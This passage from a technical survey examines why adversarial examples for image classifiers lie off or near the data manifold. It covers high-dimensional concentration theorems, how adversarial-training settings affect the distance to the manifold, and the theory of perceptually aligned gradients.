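Shamir and colleagues explain the result geometrically instead. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $\epsilon$ below the cats and $\epsilon$ above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down by $2\epsilon$ and the guacamole up by $2\epsilon$. The second network's boundary stays close to these displaced images but bends about $\epsilon$ back toward the originals to fit the new labels. It ends up $\epsilon$ below the original cats and $\epsilon$ above the original guacamole, almost exactly where the first boundary was, so natural cats fall on its cat side.

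This explanation works only if the second set of dimples has roughly the right depth, because the second network would mislabel the natural images if the boundary bent back by more than $2\epsilon$. In the geometric account, all natural images lie at the same height, so off-manifold directions carry no information about them, whereas in the feature account, natural images of cats and guacamole already differ slightly in those directions. If one could remove these differences without changing the visible content, accuracy on natural images should fall only under the feature account.

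Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary, with non-robust features corresponding to off-manifold directions. The offsets in Haldar, Xing and Song's theorem have elements of both, since they are small and perpendicular to the main signal but still help identify the class. If natural images form a thin layer instead of a surface with no thickness, both accounts could describe the same small variation through the layer.

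Superposition in the network's internal representation is another possible explanation. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular, so a change in one feature slightly affects how strongly the network detects others. An attacker could make many small changes to unrelated features, each chosen so that its side effects favour the wrong class. The total effect could be large even though the perturbation looks meaningless. This explanation doesn't require natural images to lie on a manifold, and under it, vulnerability would depend on how many features a network represents in each layer.

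### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorems derive vulnerability from high dimension alone, regardless of how the classifier was trained. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie close to any set that fills at least half of the space. Gilmer and colleagues' result for spheres is one such theorem. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the assumptions behind these theorems hold for real images.

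One of the most general theorems, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It applies to any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the space. An image from that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

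where $U$ is the highest probability density of the class. If the class were spread evenly over the whole space, $U$ would be 1 and the probability at $\epsilon = 1$ would exceed 99%. That is a short distance for CIFAR-10, where opposite corners of the space are about 55 apart.

Natural images are far less spread out. If the images in a class used only 93% of the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, they would occupy about $10^{-97}$ of the space, so $U$ would be at least $10^{97}$. The formula would then give no useful guarantee for any $\epsilon$ below about 8, which is far larger than the common limit of 0.5. A class confined to a thin manifold would be much more concentrated than this.

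Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by reducing high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes. The fraction of the space that each class occupied shrank exponentially as resolution increased. This undermines the theorems' main assumption, because a robust classifier could in principle exist if the classes are concentrated and separated enough. But adversarial examples became easier to find at higher resolutions across a range of networks, including some designed to be robust. Forcing a network to choose a particular wrong label took only slightly larger perturbations than causing any error, and the difference shrank as resolution increased.

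Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits are a useful comparison, because the linear classifier was no more vulnerable at the higher resolution. They enlarged the digits by interpolation and added noise, so the larger images had more pixels but no new detail apart from that noise. Reducing a photograph removes real detail, so the high-resolution networks had more fine patterns to learn from as well as more dimensions. Training the same networks on the reduced photographs, enlarged again by interpolation, would help separate the two effects.

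## How attack settings during training change the distance

An attack with a fixed, large budget produces adversarial examples closer to the manifold when the network was adversarially trained, and closer still when the training budget was larger. This finding comes mainly from one experiment on small networks. Researchers know much less about how the training attack's norm, objective and number of steps affect the distance.

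### Measuring the distance for different training attacks

The experiment comes from *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, a 2019 workshop paper by Kim, Seo and Jeon. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to [-1, 1]. The networks had two convolutional layers for the first two datasets and four for CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, they labelled 98.6%, 90.6% and 73.6% of the test images correctly, respectively.

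They then trained networks on adversarial examples alone, without mixing in clean images. A 40-step PGD attack produced the examples. Between networks, they varied the attack's norm, its budget and its objective, which was either the cross-entropy loss or the Carlini–Wagner objective. The latter is the gap between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the correct one:

$$\max_{j \ne y} Z_j(x') - Z_y(x'),$$

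where $Z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ before it converts the scores to probabilities.

| Dataset | $\ell_2$ training budgets | $\ell_\infty$ training budgets | $\ell_2$ length if every pixel value uses the $\ell_\infty$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 1, 2, 4 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.4, 2.8, 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.28, 0.55, 1.1 |

On the more common [0, 1] scale, all these numbers would be half as large. The largest $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 would be about 2.5/255, less than a third of the usual 8/255, so the $\ell_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10 was fairly mild. The largest $\ell_2$ budget would be 0.8, above the common 0.5.

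Kim, Seo and Jeon attacked every network with the same method, PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an $\ell_2$ budget of 12. They chose the $\ell_2$ norm because it preserves the direction of the gradient, which an $\ell_\infty$ attack distorts. They discarded attacks that failed to change the label, projected the remaining adversarial images with a VAE-GAN, and plotted histograms of the distances alongside those of clean test images.

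On all three datasets, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the estimated manifold than those for ordinary networks. Larger attack budgets during training reduced the distance further, and the adversarial images also looked more natural.

### What the experiment can show

A perturbation of length 12 is 7.5 times the largest $\ell_2$ training budget for CIFAR-10 and three times the largest for MNIST. On the [0, 1] scale its length is 6, enough to turn 36 MNIST pixels from black to white. An attack of this size can add or erase a short stroke, so some of the altered digits may really belong to another class. Such a digit could lie close to the manifold because it has become a plausible example of the new class, and it would then no longer be an adversarial example in the strict sense.

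Every attack had the same budget, so the result mostly concerns the direction of perturbations. It may not hold for the shortest successful attacks, which adversarial training makes longer. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measured this increase on Fashion-MNIST, using 1,000 random images each from the training and test sets. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ attack increased the shortest $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary as well.

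Discarding failed attacks was reasonable, because keeping them would have counted unaltered images as adversarial examples very close to the manifold. Kim, Seo and Jeon explain that the perturbations in these attacks were probably zero because the loss had saturated, which leaves PGD without a gradient to follow.

But the images that remain may differ from one network to another. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) found that successful attacks on adversarially trained networks were concentrated among test images far from the training data. A VAE-GAN probably reconstructs these images less accurately, which would make adversarially trained networks' examples look farther from the manifold. The result runs in the opposite direction, so this selection effect can't easily explain it. The effect should also be small, because few networks will resist a perturbation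 several times their training budget.

A more serious alternative explanation is that adversarial training makes perturbations smoother. Kim, Seo and Jeon observed that networks trained with $\ell_2$ attacks had smooth gradients. Their CIFAR-10 decoder produces 3,072 pixel values from 128 numbers, so it can probably reproduce broad patches of colour better than fine static. A smooth perturbation could therefore get a shorter distance than static of the same length, even if it resembles no real object. They compared the adversarial examples with clean images but not with random perturbations. Adding smooth and rough random patterns of length 12 would show how much of the effect comes from smoothness alone.

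The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because the results are histograms without average distances. The CIFAR-10 network mislabels a quarter of clean images, so it may rely on different features from a modern network and respond differently to adversarial training.

### The tilt conjecture

Kim, Seo and Jeon conjectured that adversarial training removes boundary tilt along directions in which the data vary little. They reasoned that a network is robust when only large perturbations substantially reduce its accuracy, and that this happens when images of different classes mirror each other across the boundary. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so if the boundary doesn't tilt toward the manifold, the gradient and adversarial perturbations point along the manifold.

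They tested this on points in a plane, drawing 3,000 points per class from two elongated bell-shaped distributions. They trained three small networks, one on the original points and two on adversarial examples with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, then attacked each with a budget of 1. The network trained on the original points had a tilted boundary, and attacks pushed points away from both classes. Adversarial training reduced this tilt, more so with the larger budget, and attacks on those networks moved points toward the other class.

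The paper's description of the data contains errors. It reports 100% test accuracy but gives both classes the same mean, (1.2, 0.1), and the same covariance matrix, which would make them impossible to separate. One of the means is probably missing a minus sign. The covariance matrix is also impossible, because it implies a correlation of about -2.2 between the two coordinates, and a correlation can't be below -1. The pictures still illustrate the idea, but nobody could reproduce the test from the printed numbers.

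How much tilt must adversarial training remove? Suppose the data lie on a line, the nearest points of the two classes are $2m$ apart, and a straight boundary crosses the line halfway between them. If an attack perpendicular to the boundary has an off-manifold share of $s$, the boundary is $m\sqrt{1-s^2}$ from the nearest points. To resist all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the classifier needs this distance to be at least $\epsilon$, which means that

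$$s \le \sqrt{1 - (\epsilon/m)^2}.$$

The share can still be as high as 0.97 when the budget is a quarter of $m$, 0.87 when it is half of $m$, and 0.44 when it is nine-tenths of $m$. Robustness therefore requires removing little of the tilt until the training budget approaches half the gap between the classes.

The plane test used large budgets relative to the data, since each coordinate ran only from -1 to 1. The budgets for photographs were probably much smaller relative to the distances between images. If two classes of CIFAR-10 images were 10 apart along a flat manifold, a classifier could be robust within a budget of 1.6 and still have perturbations with an off-manifold share of 0.95. If adversarial training turns perturbations further toward the manifold than this, the cause must be something about how networks learn, because robustness within the budget doesn't require it.

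*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reports a similar test on a known manifold. The data were 1,000 points on a circle in two dimensions, and the training attack moved them only perpendicular to the circle. As the perturbation budget used in training increased, the decision boundary became perpendicular to the circle. This supports the conjecture more directly, because the attack never moved points along the manifold, so the change must have come from off-manifold perturbations.

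Both tests have only one off-manifold direction, whereas CIFAR-10 images have thousands. They also don't rule out the account of Shamir and colleagues, in which adversarial training deepens the dimples instead of removing the tilt. One could test this by taking an off-manifold perturbation that fools the ordinary network and checking whether a longer version fools the adversarially trained one. If the tilt has disappeared, even a much longer perturbation may not fool the adversarially trained network.

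### Larger training budgets

No later study appears to have repeated the distance measurement with larger networks or a better image generator. The closest is by Bordt and colleagues, who measured the direction of input gradients. For MNIST digits on a known ten-dimensional manifold, the average on-manifold share was 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for one trained with $\ell_2$ attacks, compared with about 0.10 for a random direction. If perturbations of fixed length had these shares, their distance from the manifold would fall by a little under a quarter, since the off-manifold share would drop from about 0.95 to 0.73. Adversarial training also raised the gradients' on-manifold share on the other datasets, including CIFAR-10-based images, but the study did not test a series of attack budgets.

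Srinivas and colleagues varied the strength of adversarial training for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. They added random perturbations of the same length either along the estimated tangent space of the image manifold or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the network's output changed. With little or no adversarial training, perpendicular perturbations changed the output more. Stronger training steadily reduced their effect, while the effect of on-manifold perturbations stayed about the same at first. With even stronger training, the on-manifold effect also fell, and so did accuracy.

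These sensitivities can be converted into off-manifold shares. A random perturbation spreads its length over all the directions available to it, so for small perturbations

$$\frac{\text{off-manifold sensitivity}}{\text{on-manifold sensitivity}} \approx \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2}{\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{d-k}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $k$ is the dimension of the tangent space and $d$ is the number of pixel values. Here $k = 128$ and $d = 3072$, so the square root is about 0.21. When the two sensitivities are equal, the off-manifold part of the gradient is still 4.8 times as long as the on-manifold part, exactly as one would expect by chance. Even if the off-manifold sensitivity is half the on-manifold sensitivity, the off-manifold share is about 0.92. A network can therefore be much less sensitive to random off-manifold changes than to random on-manifold ones while its adversarial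 perturbations still point mostly off the manifold.

The distance result may not extend to larger attack budgets, because once the on-manifold sensitivity starts falling too, a larger budget need not reduce the off-manifold share any further. Srinivas and colleagues also compared the gradients with the scores of a diffusion model. The resemblance peaked at an intermediate training strength and then declined, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. The distance experiment may have covered only budgets at which stronger training still helps. However, resemblance to a score isn't the same as distance, so this remains to be tested.

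Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks with random noise or penalised large gradients, so reducing off-manifold sensitivity does not require adversarial examples. Any training that discourages sensitivity in all directions may have this effect, because a network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart but needs off-manifold sensitivity much less.

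The training budget can also vary from image to image. Yi, Lai and Li (2024), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, first measured attacks on a VGG-16 network after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The perturbations made angles of 57° to 81° with the estimated tangent space. The average was 74°, which corresponds to an off-manifold share of 0.96.

One training method calculates the length of each perturbation's on-manifold part. The network then trains on perturbed images from the half of the batch where these parts are longest, and on clean images from the other half. Compared with standard adversarial training, this improved accuracy on clean images without reducing robustness. The argument for this method is that perturbations with large off-manifold parts distort the decision boundary more than necessary.

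This can still fit the tilt conjecture, in which off-manifold perturbations straighten the boundary, because the perturbations Yi and colleagues keep for training are also mostly off-manifold. Even the 57° perturbation has an off-manifold share of 0.84. They didn't report how far the resulting networks' adversarial examples lie from the manifold, which would show whether leaving out the other half of the perturbations affects that distance.

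For larger models, the best evidence concerns the dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds rather than distance from the natural image manifold. A network's perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all inputs, including unnatural ones, that it confidently assigns to that class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and finds that those with higher robust accuracy have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, two methods estimated about 250 and 150 dimensions, while the same methods estimated about 10 and 24 for natural images.

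This fits the idea that robust networks accept fewer unnatural images, but a low-dimensional set can still lie far from natural images. The networks on RobustBench also differ in many ways besides their training budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### Norm, objective and number of steps

In the distance experiment, adversarial training with either norm brought adversarial examples closer to the manifold. The norms are hard to compare fairly because the same $\epsilon$ allows very different perturbations under each. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 permits an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.1, which lies between the two larger $\ell_2$ budgets. Matching networks by clean or robust accuracy would also be reasonable, but Kim, Seo and Jeon did neither for their distance measurements.

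Gradients from networks trained with $\ell_\infty$ attacks looked sparse but discontinuous, while those from $\ell_2$ training looked smoother and less sparse. If the VAE-GAN favours smooth changes, it could make $\ell_2$-trained networks look closer to the manifold even when people would find both kinds of perturbation equally natural.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the attack's norm, budget and number of steps on larger networks but didn't measure distance. They trained eleven ResNet-18 networks on each of three datasets. After adversarial training, maps of the networks' sensitivity to each pixel were sparser and concentrated on the outlines of objects.

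Zhang and Zhu also tested the networks on stylised images, in which an algorithm replaces the textures but largely preserves the shapes. To allow for differences in ordinary accuracy, they counted only images that a network had labelled correctly before stylisation. The table gives some of their results for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The budgets use their labels, and robust accuracy is measured against an $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack.

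| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 0.01% | 7.3% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$, budget 1 | 69.4% | 0.18% | 18.3% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$, budget 4 | 61.9% | 6.9% | 20.5% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$, budget 8 | 54.4% | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$, budget 4 | 64.2% | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$, budget 12 | 53.4% | 14.8% | 19.3% |
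| One-step attack, budget 8 | 66.2% | 0.01% | 15.1% |

Training with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ budget more than doubled accuracy on stylised images. Larger budgets improved that accuracy only a little more, but made the networks far more robust. The $\ell_2$ networks with budgets of 4 and 12 showed the same pattern. So a network can come to rely more on shapes without becoming much more robust. It is unclear whether distance to the manifold changes mostly at small budgets, like the use of shapes, or gradually as the budget grows, like robustness. The histograms of Kim, Seo and Jeon suggest a gradual change.

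As a control, Zhang and Zhu underfitted an ordinary network so that its clean accuracy was similar to the adversarially trained networks'. It labelled only 7.2% of the stylised images correctly, so poor accuracy alone doesn't explain the shift toward shapes. A similar control in the distance experiment would show whether weaker classifiers generally have adversarial examples closer to the manifold.

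The choice between the two objectives should matter less than the choice of norm. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,(\nabla_x Z_j - \nabla_x Z_y),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the network assigns to class $j$. If a single wrong class has nearly all of the probability not given to the correct class, only its term matters. The gradient then points in the same direction as that of the Carlini–Wagner objective and differs only in length, which PGD ignores. The objectives can differ when several wrong classes are plausible, or when the network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Kim, Seo and Jeon used both objectives in training but measured all the distances with cross-entropy attacks, and they reported no separate effect of the objective.

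Nobody seems to have measured how the number of attack steps changes the distance while keeping everything else fixed. Kim, Seo and Jeon always used 40 steps. Srinivas and colleagues used only three on the smaller ImageNet images, and the gradients still came to resemble the diffusion model's scores. This suggests that gradients can become more natural without many steps.

Training with one attack step can be too little to make a network robust. In Zhang and Zhu's experiment, one-step training with a budget of 8 gave 34% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but no measurable robustness on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet network may have learned to curve its loss near each training image, so that one large step misses errors that several smaller steps would find. It still did twice as well as the ordinary network on stylised images, so its training had changed more than the curvature. Measuring how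 far this network's adversarial examples lie from the manifold would help show whether they can move closer to it without any gain in robustness.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varies only the attack and its budget during training, as a test of their effect on distance would need to. It also records the average perturbation length under three norms, which makes attacks easier to compare. But it uses single-step attacks and studies the networks' internal representations, so it doesn't show how attack settings change the distance in pixel space.

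### Large attacks that produce the target class

The effect of adversarial training is visible in targeted attacks, which try to make a network predict a chosen class. These attacks hardly change the picture when the network is an ordinary one. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran targeted PGD with very large budgets on adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The altered pictures came to resemble the target class, and the method could also generate new pictures.

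To generate a picture, they do the following:

1. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to the pixel values of images in the target class.
2. Draw a random starting image from it, which usually looks like a blurry patch of colour.
3. Use PGD to reduce the loss for the target class, keeping the result within a large $\ell_2$ distance of the starting image.

No image generator is involved, so any natural-looking detail has to come from the classifier. This complements the distance experiment, where every attack started from a natural image and could only preserve or damage its naturalness. Here the attack starts from an unnatural image and makes it more natural.

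| Task | Training budget ($\ell_2$) | Attack budget ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating CIFAR-10 images | 0.5 | 30 |
| Generating ImageNet images | 3 | 40 |
| Turning horses into zebras and back | 5 | 60 |
| Changing one kind of animal into another | 3.5 | 300 |

The attack budgets are about 12 to 86 times the training budgets. In ImageNet generation, pixel values typically change by about 26 of 255 steps, similar to the 28 steps in the CIFAR-10 distance experiment. A budget of 300 hardly restricts the attack on ImageNet-size images. Training makes a network resist only small perturbations, but its gradients remain informative at much larger ones.

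Santurkar and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 1.0 produced images that looked almost the same as those from a network trained with 0.5. This is weaker evidence than a distance measurement, because images can look alike and still differ in their distance from the manifold. *MAGIC* (2022) instead generates images with what it calls a "quasi-robust" classifier, which is trained with a small budget and keeps high accuracy on clean images. It also describes as a conjecture the claim that adversarial training confines gradients to the region near the manifold.

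The choice of norm mattered in at least one case. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a network with $\ell_\infty$ attacks to distinguish horses from zebras, its gradients didn't turn zebras into convincing horses. The network seemed to associate horses with blue sky. They attribute such failures to tasks that are too simple, where a network can succeed by using the background without learning what the animals look like. Since adding blue sky to a photograph can be a natural change, the example shows why resemblance to the target class and distance to the manifold need separate tests. It can't show on its own that $\ell_2$ training is generally better.

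Santurkar and colleagues' generated images score better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one standard measure of quality and worse on another. The Inception score is high when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and they cover many classes. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' images scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN. But on FID, where lower is better, they scored 36.0, against 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which also fool the classifier used to compute the Inception score. If so, a picture with recognisable features of the target class can also contain unnatural patterns that raise a classifier's confidence.

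## Why robust models have gradients that point along the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues proved that a network's input gradient lies along the manifold exactly to the extent that small random steps off the manifold leave its output unchanged. They also argue that robust training produces such gradients because fitting the labels requires sensitivity to changes along the manifold but not to changes off it. The proof is simple and sound, but the argument about training is informal and rests mainly on experiments.

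### Perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks as images, after only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The gradients lined up with edges and other relevant features of the input image, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. The CIFAR-10 networks showed this even though they were trained with perturbation budgets of only 4/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and 0.314 under $\ell_2$, both below the common ones. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks with $\ell_2$ budgets 15 times as large as in training often produced images that looked like another class.

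Tsipras and colleagues attributed this to invariance. Adversarial training makes a network ignore small perturbations that people also ignore, so its responses should become more like those of human vision. This explains what the network stops responding to, but not why people should recognise the features it still responds to.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, gave the property its name and found it in networks made robust by another method, randomized smoothing. A smoothed network averages the outputs of a base network $f$ over random noise:

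$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+u)].$$

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 with $\sigma = 0.5$, estimated its gradient from 20 noise samples at each step, and ran targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs with an $\ell_2$ budget of 40. The altered photographs resembled the target class. The attack tended to produce a single object when the smoothing used more noise, and to scatter features of the class across the picture when it used less. They also generated new images from random starting points, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. These images looked like the chosen class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

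Researchers have used the name for different things, and Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three phenomena:

- The gradient at an image highlights the features that matter for its class.
- Following the gradient repeatedly turns an image into one of a chosen class.
- Averaging a network's gradient over noisy copies of an image, a technique called SmoothGrad, gives a visually sharper picture than the plain gradient.

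Kaur and colleagues used "perceptually aligned gradients" to mean that following a model's gradient can generate an image of a class. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022), Ganz, Kawar and Elad used the term for how the gradient itself looks, and they trained networks to have such gradients. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that the early evidence for this alignment was mostly visual.

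### Small noise and the tangent space

Srinivas and colleagues replaced the visual criterion with two definitions. Let $f$ be one output of the network, such as the probability of a class, and let $u$ be random noise of equal variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, with perpendicular part $u_{\text{off}}$. The network is $\rho$-off-manifold robust at $x$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} \le \rho.$$

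Its gradient is $\rho$-aligned with the manifold if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2} \le \rho,$$

where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the tangent space. Their Theorem 1 states that the two conditions are the same when the noise is very small.

The proof takes three steps:

1. For small noise, the output changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$.
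2. The average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$ for noise in all directions. For the perpendicular part alone, it is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|_2^2$.
3. Dividing the second quantity by the first cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the fraction in the alignment condition.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the network was trained or what the images show, so it relates robustness to a geometric property without explaining why a network would have either property. For larger noise, it also requires the manifold to be fairly flat, because a perpendicular step from a curved manifold can land near another part of it.

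The fraction $\rho$ is the square of the off-manifold share, which gives a direct link to distance. From a point on a flat manifold, one $\ell_2$ step of size $e$ along the gradient ends at a distance of

$$e\sqrt{\rho}$$

from the manifold. With $\rho = 0.96$ the distance is $0.98e$, and with $\rho = 0.5$ it is still $0.71e$. Halving the distance takes a $\rho$ of about 0.25. A lower $\rho$ could account for the shorter distances that Kim, Seo and Jeon measured at a fixed budget, provided the gradient stays aligned over the many steps of a large attack.

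### The gradient of an ideal classifier

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each class its true probability given the image, so no classifier has a lower error rate. If the classes are equally common, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j).$$

The terms on the right are the scores of the individual classes, as a diffusion model would estimate them. Srinivas and colleagues take each of these scores to be tangent to the manifold. The classifier's gradient is a weighted sum of them, so it must be tangent too. Because the probabilities are undefined off the manifold, Srinivas and colleagues use a slightly noisy version of the data distribution that covers the whole space.

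The step from scores to tangent vectors also assumes that all classes share one manifold. The score of a class's noisy distribution has a perpendicular part wherever the image is off that class's manifold, and this part points back toward the manifold. When the classes share a manifold, these parts are nearly equal and cancel in the subtraction, but they don't cancel when the classes lie on separate sheets. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's example of two parallel squares, only the position between the squares reveals the class, so even the ideal classifier has a gradient perpendicular to both. The result therefore applies when images of one class can change into images of another along the manifold, and nobody has established how far this is true of photographs.

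Srinivas and colleagues go further and claim that the ideal gradient lies on a smaller signal manifold. They use a mask to divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the label. If cats and dogs are photographed against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. When the distractor contributes the same score to every class, the subtraction removes that contribution, so the gradient is zero on the distractor. From this result, their Theorem 2, they hypothesize that people find gradients meaningful if and only if the gradients lie on the signal manifold.

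The theorem holds only if the background adds no information about the label once the object's pixels are known. A background can be independent of the label and still fail this condition. Suppose an object pixel equals the label plus the brightness of the lighting, and a background pixel equals the brightness alone. The background pixel is independent of the label, but the best classifier subtracts it from the object pixel, so the gradient at the background pixel isn't zero.

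Some datasets also have no distractor. On ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is informative and the rest of the image is blank. In large datasets with many classes, backgrounds usually contain information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues accept that in such cases even the ideal gradient wouldn't single out part of the image.

### Why a uniform penalty acts mostly off the manifold

Robust training methods treat all directions alike, so it is surprising that they reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

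$$\text{loss on the data} + \lambda\|\nabla f_{\text{on}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|_2^2.$$

The training images lie on the manifold, so a model must be somewhat sensitive to changes along it to fit their labels. The loss therefore opposes the penalty on this sensitivity, but nothing opposes the penalty on off-manifold sensitivity.

A model with two inputs makes this concrete. Let the output be $a x_1 + b x_2$, let the correct output be $x_1$, and let $x_2$ be zero for all the data. If $x_1$ has variance 1, training with squared error minimises

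$$(1-a)^2 + \lambda(a^2 + b^2).$$

The on-manifold weight $a$ settles at $1/(1+\lambda)$. The best value for the off-manifold weight $b$ is zero, but gradient descent shrinks it only as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. In the table, $b$ starts at 1 and training runs until $t = 100$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | On-manifold weight $a$ | Off-manifold weight $b$ | $\rho$ |
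|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A small penalty removes the off-manifold weight with almost no effect on the fit, but a larger one damages the fit. Real networks use the same parameters for on-manifold and off-manifold directions, so they can't adjust the two separately. Srinivas and colleagues assume that networks can do this, and acknowledge that their argument is inexact when the signal manifold is smaller than the data manifold.

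Their other argument is that when a linear model is trained with a penalty on large weights, its final weight vector is a weighted sum of training images. If those images lie in a flat subspace, so does the weight vector, and perturbations perpendicular to that subspace don't change the model's output. In a deep network, such a penalty could also shrink the random initial weights that don't affect the output on natural images, which are one proposed source of off-manifold vulnerability.

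Adversarial training has no explicit gradient penalty, but it acts like one when the budget is small. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, show this by treating the loss as linear around each image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1.$$

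For $\ell_2$ attacks, the penalty is the gradient's Euclidean length, so the argument still holds fairly well. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which doesn't split neatly into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. That penalty favours gradients that are zero for most pixels, which is consistent with the sparse gradients that Kim, Seo and Jeon saw after $\ell_\infty$ training.

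### Tests on photographs

The main evidence comes from measuring the sensitivity of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Srinivas and colleagues tried adversarial training, training on noisy images, a gradient penalty, and a penalty on output changes under noise. In every case, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, and accuracy dropped steeply only when on-manifold sensitivity fell too, as the trade-off argument predicts.

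Srinivas and colleagues describe three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradient's resemblance to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high but falling | roughly constant | high | low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | below on-manifold sensitivity | roughly constant | still high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | low | falling | falling steeply | falling |

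They conclude that a network shouldn't be more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and that benchmarks should measure on-manifold and off-manifold robustness separately. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) supports the idea that a middle range of robustness is useful. Its networks, adversarially trained with small perturbations, had recognisable gradients and about the same accuracy as ordinary networks, but weren't very robust.

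The threshold for the middle regime is lenient, because a network equally sensitive to on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations has a $\rho$ of 0.96, no better than chance. For $\rho$ to fall to a half, off-manifold sensitivity must be about a fifth of on-manifold sensitivity.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which uses robust networks to find realistic changes to an image, cites this theory for the claim that these networks' gradients are forced to lie approximately in the tangent space. This claim is stronger than the measurements support. Even on MNIST digits with a known manifold, Bordt and colleagues found an average on-manifold share of 0.68 after adversarial training, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.54.

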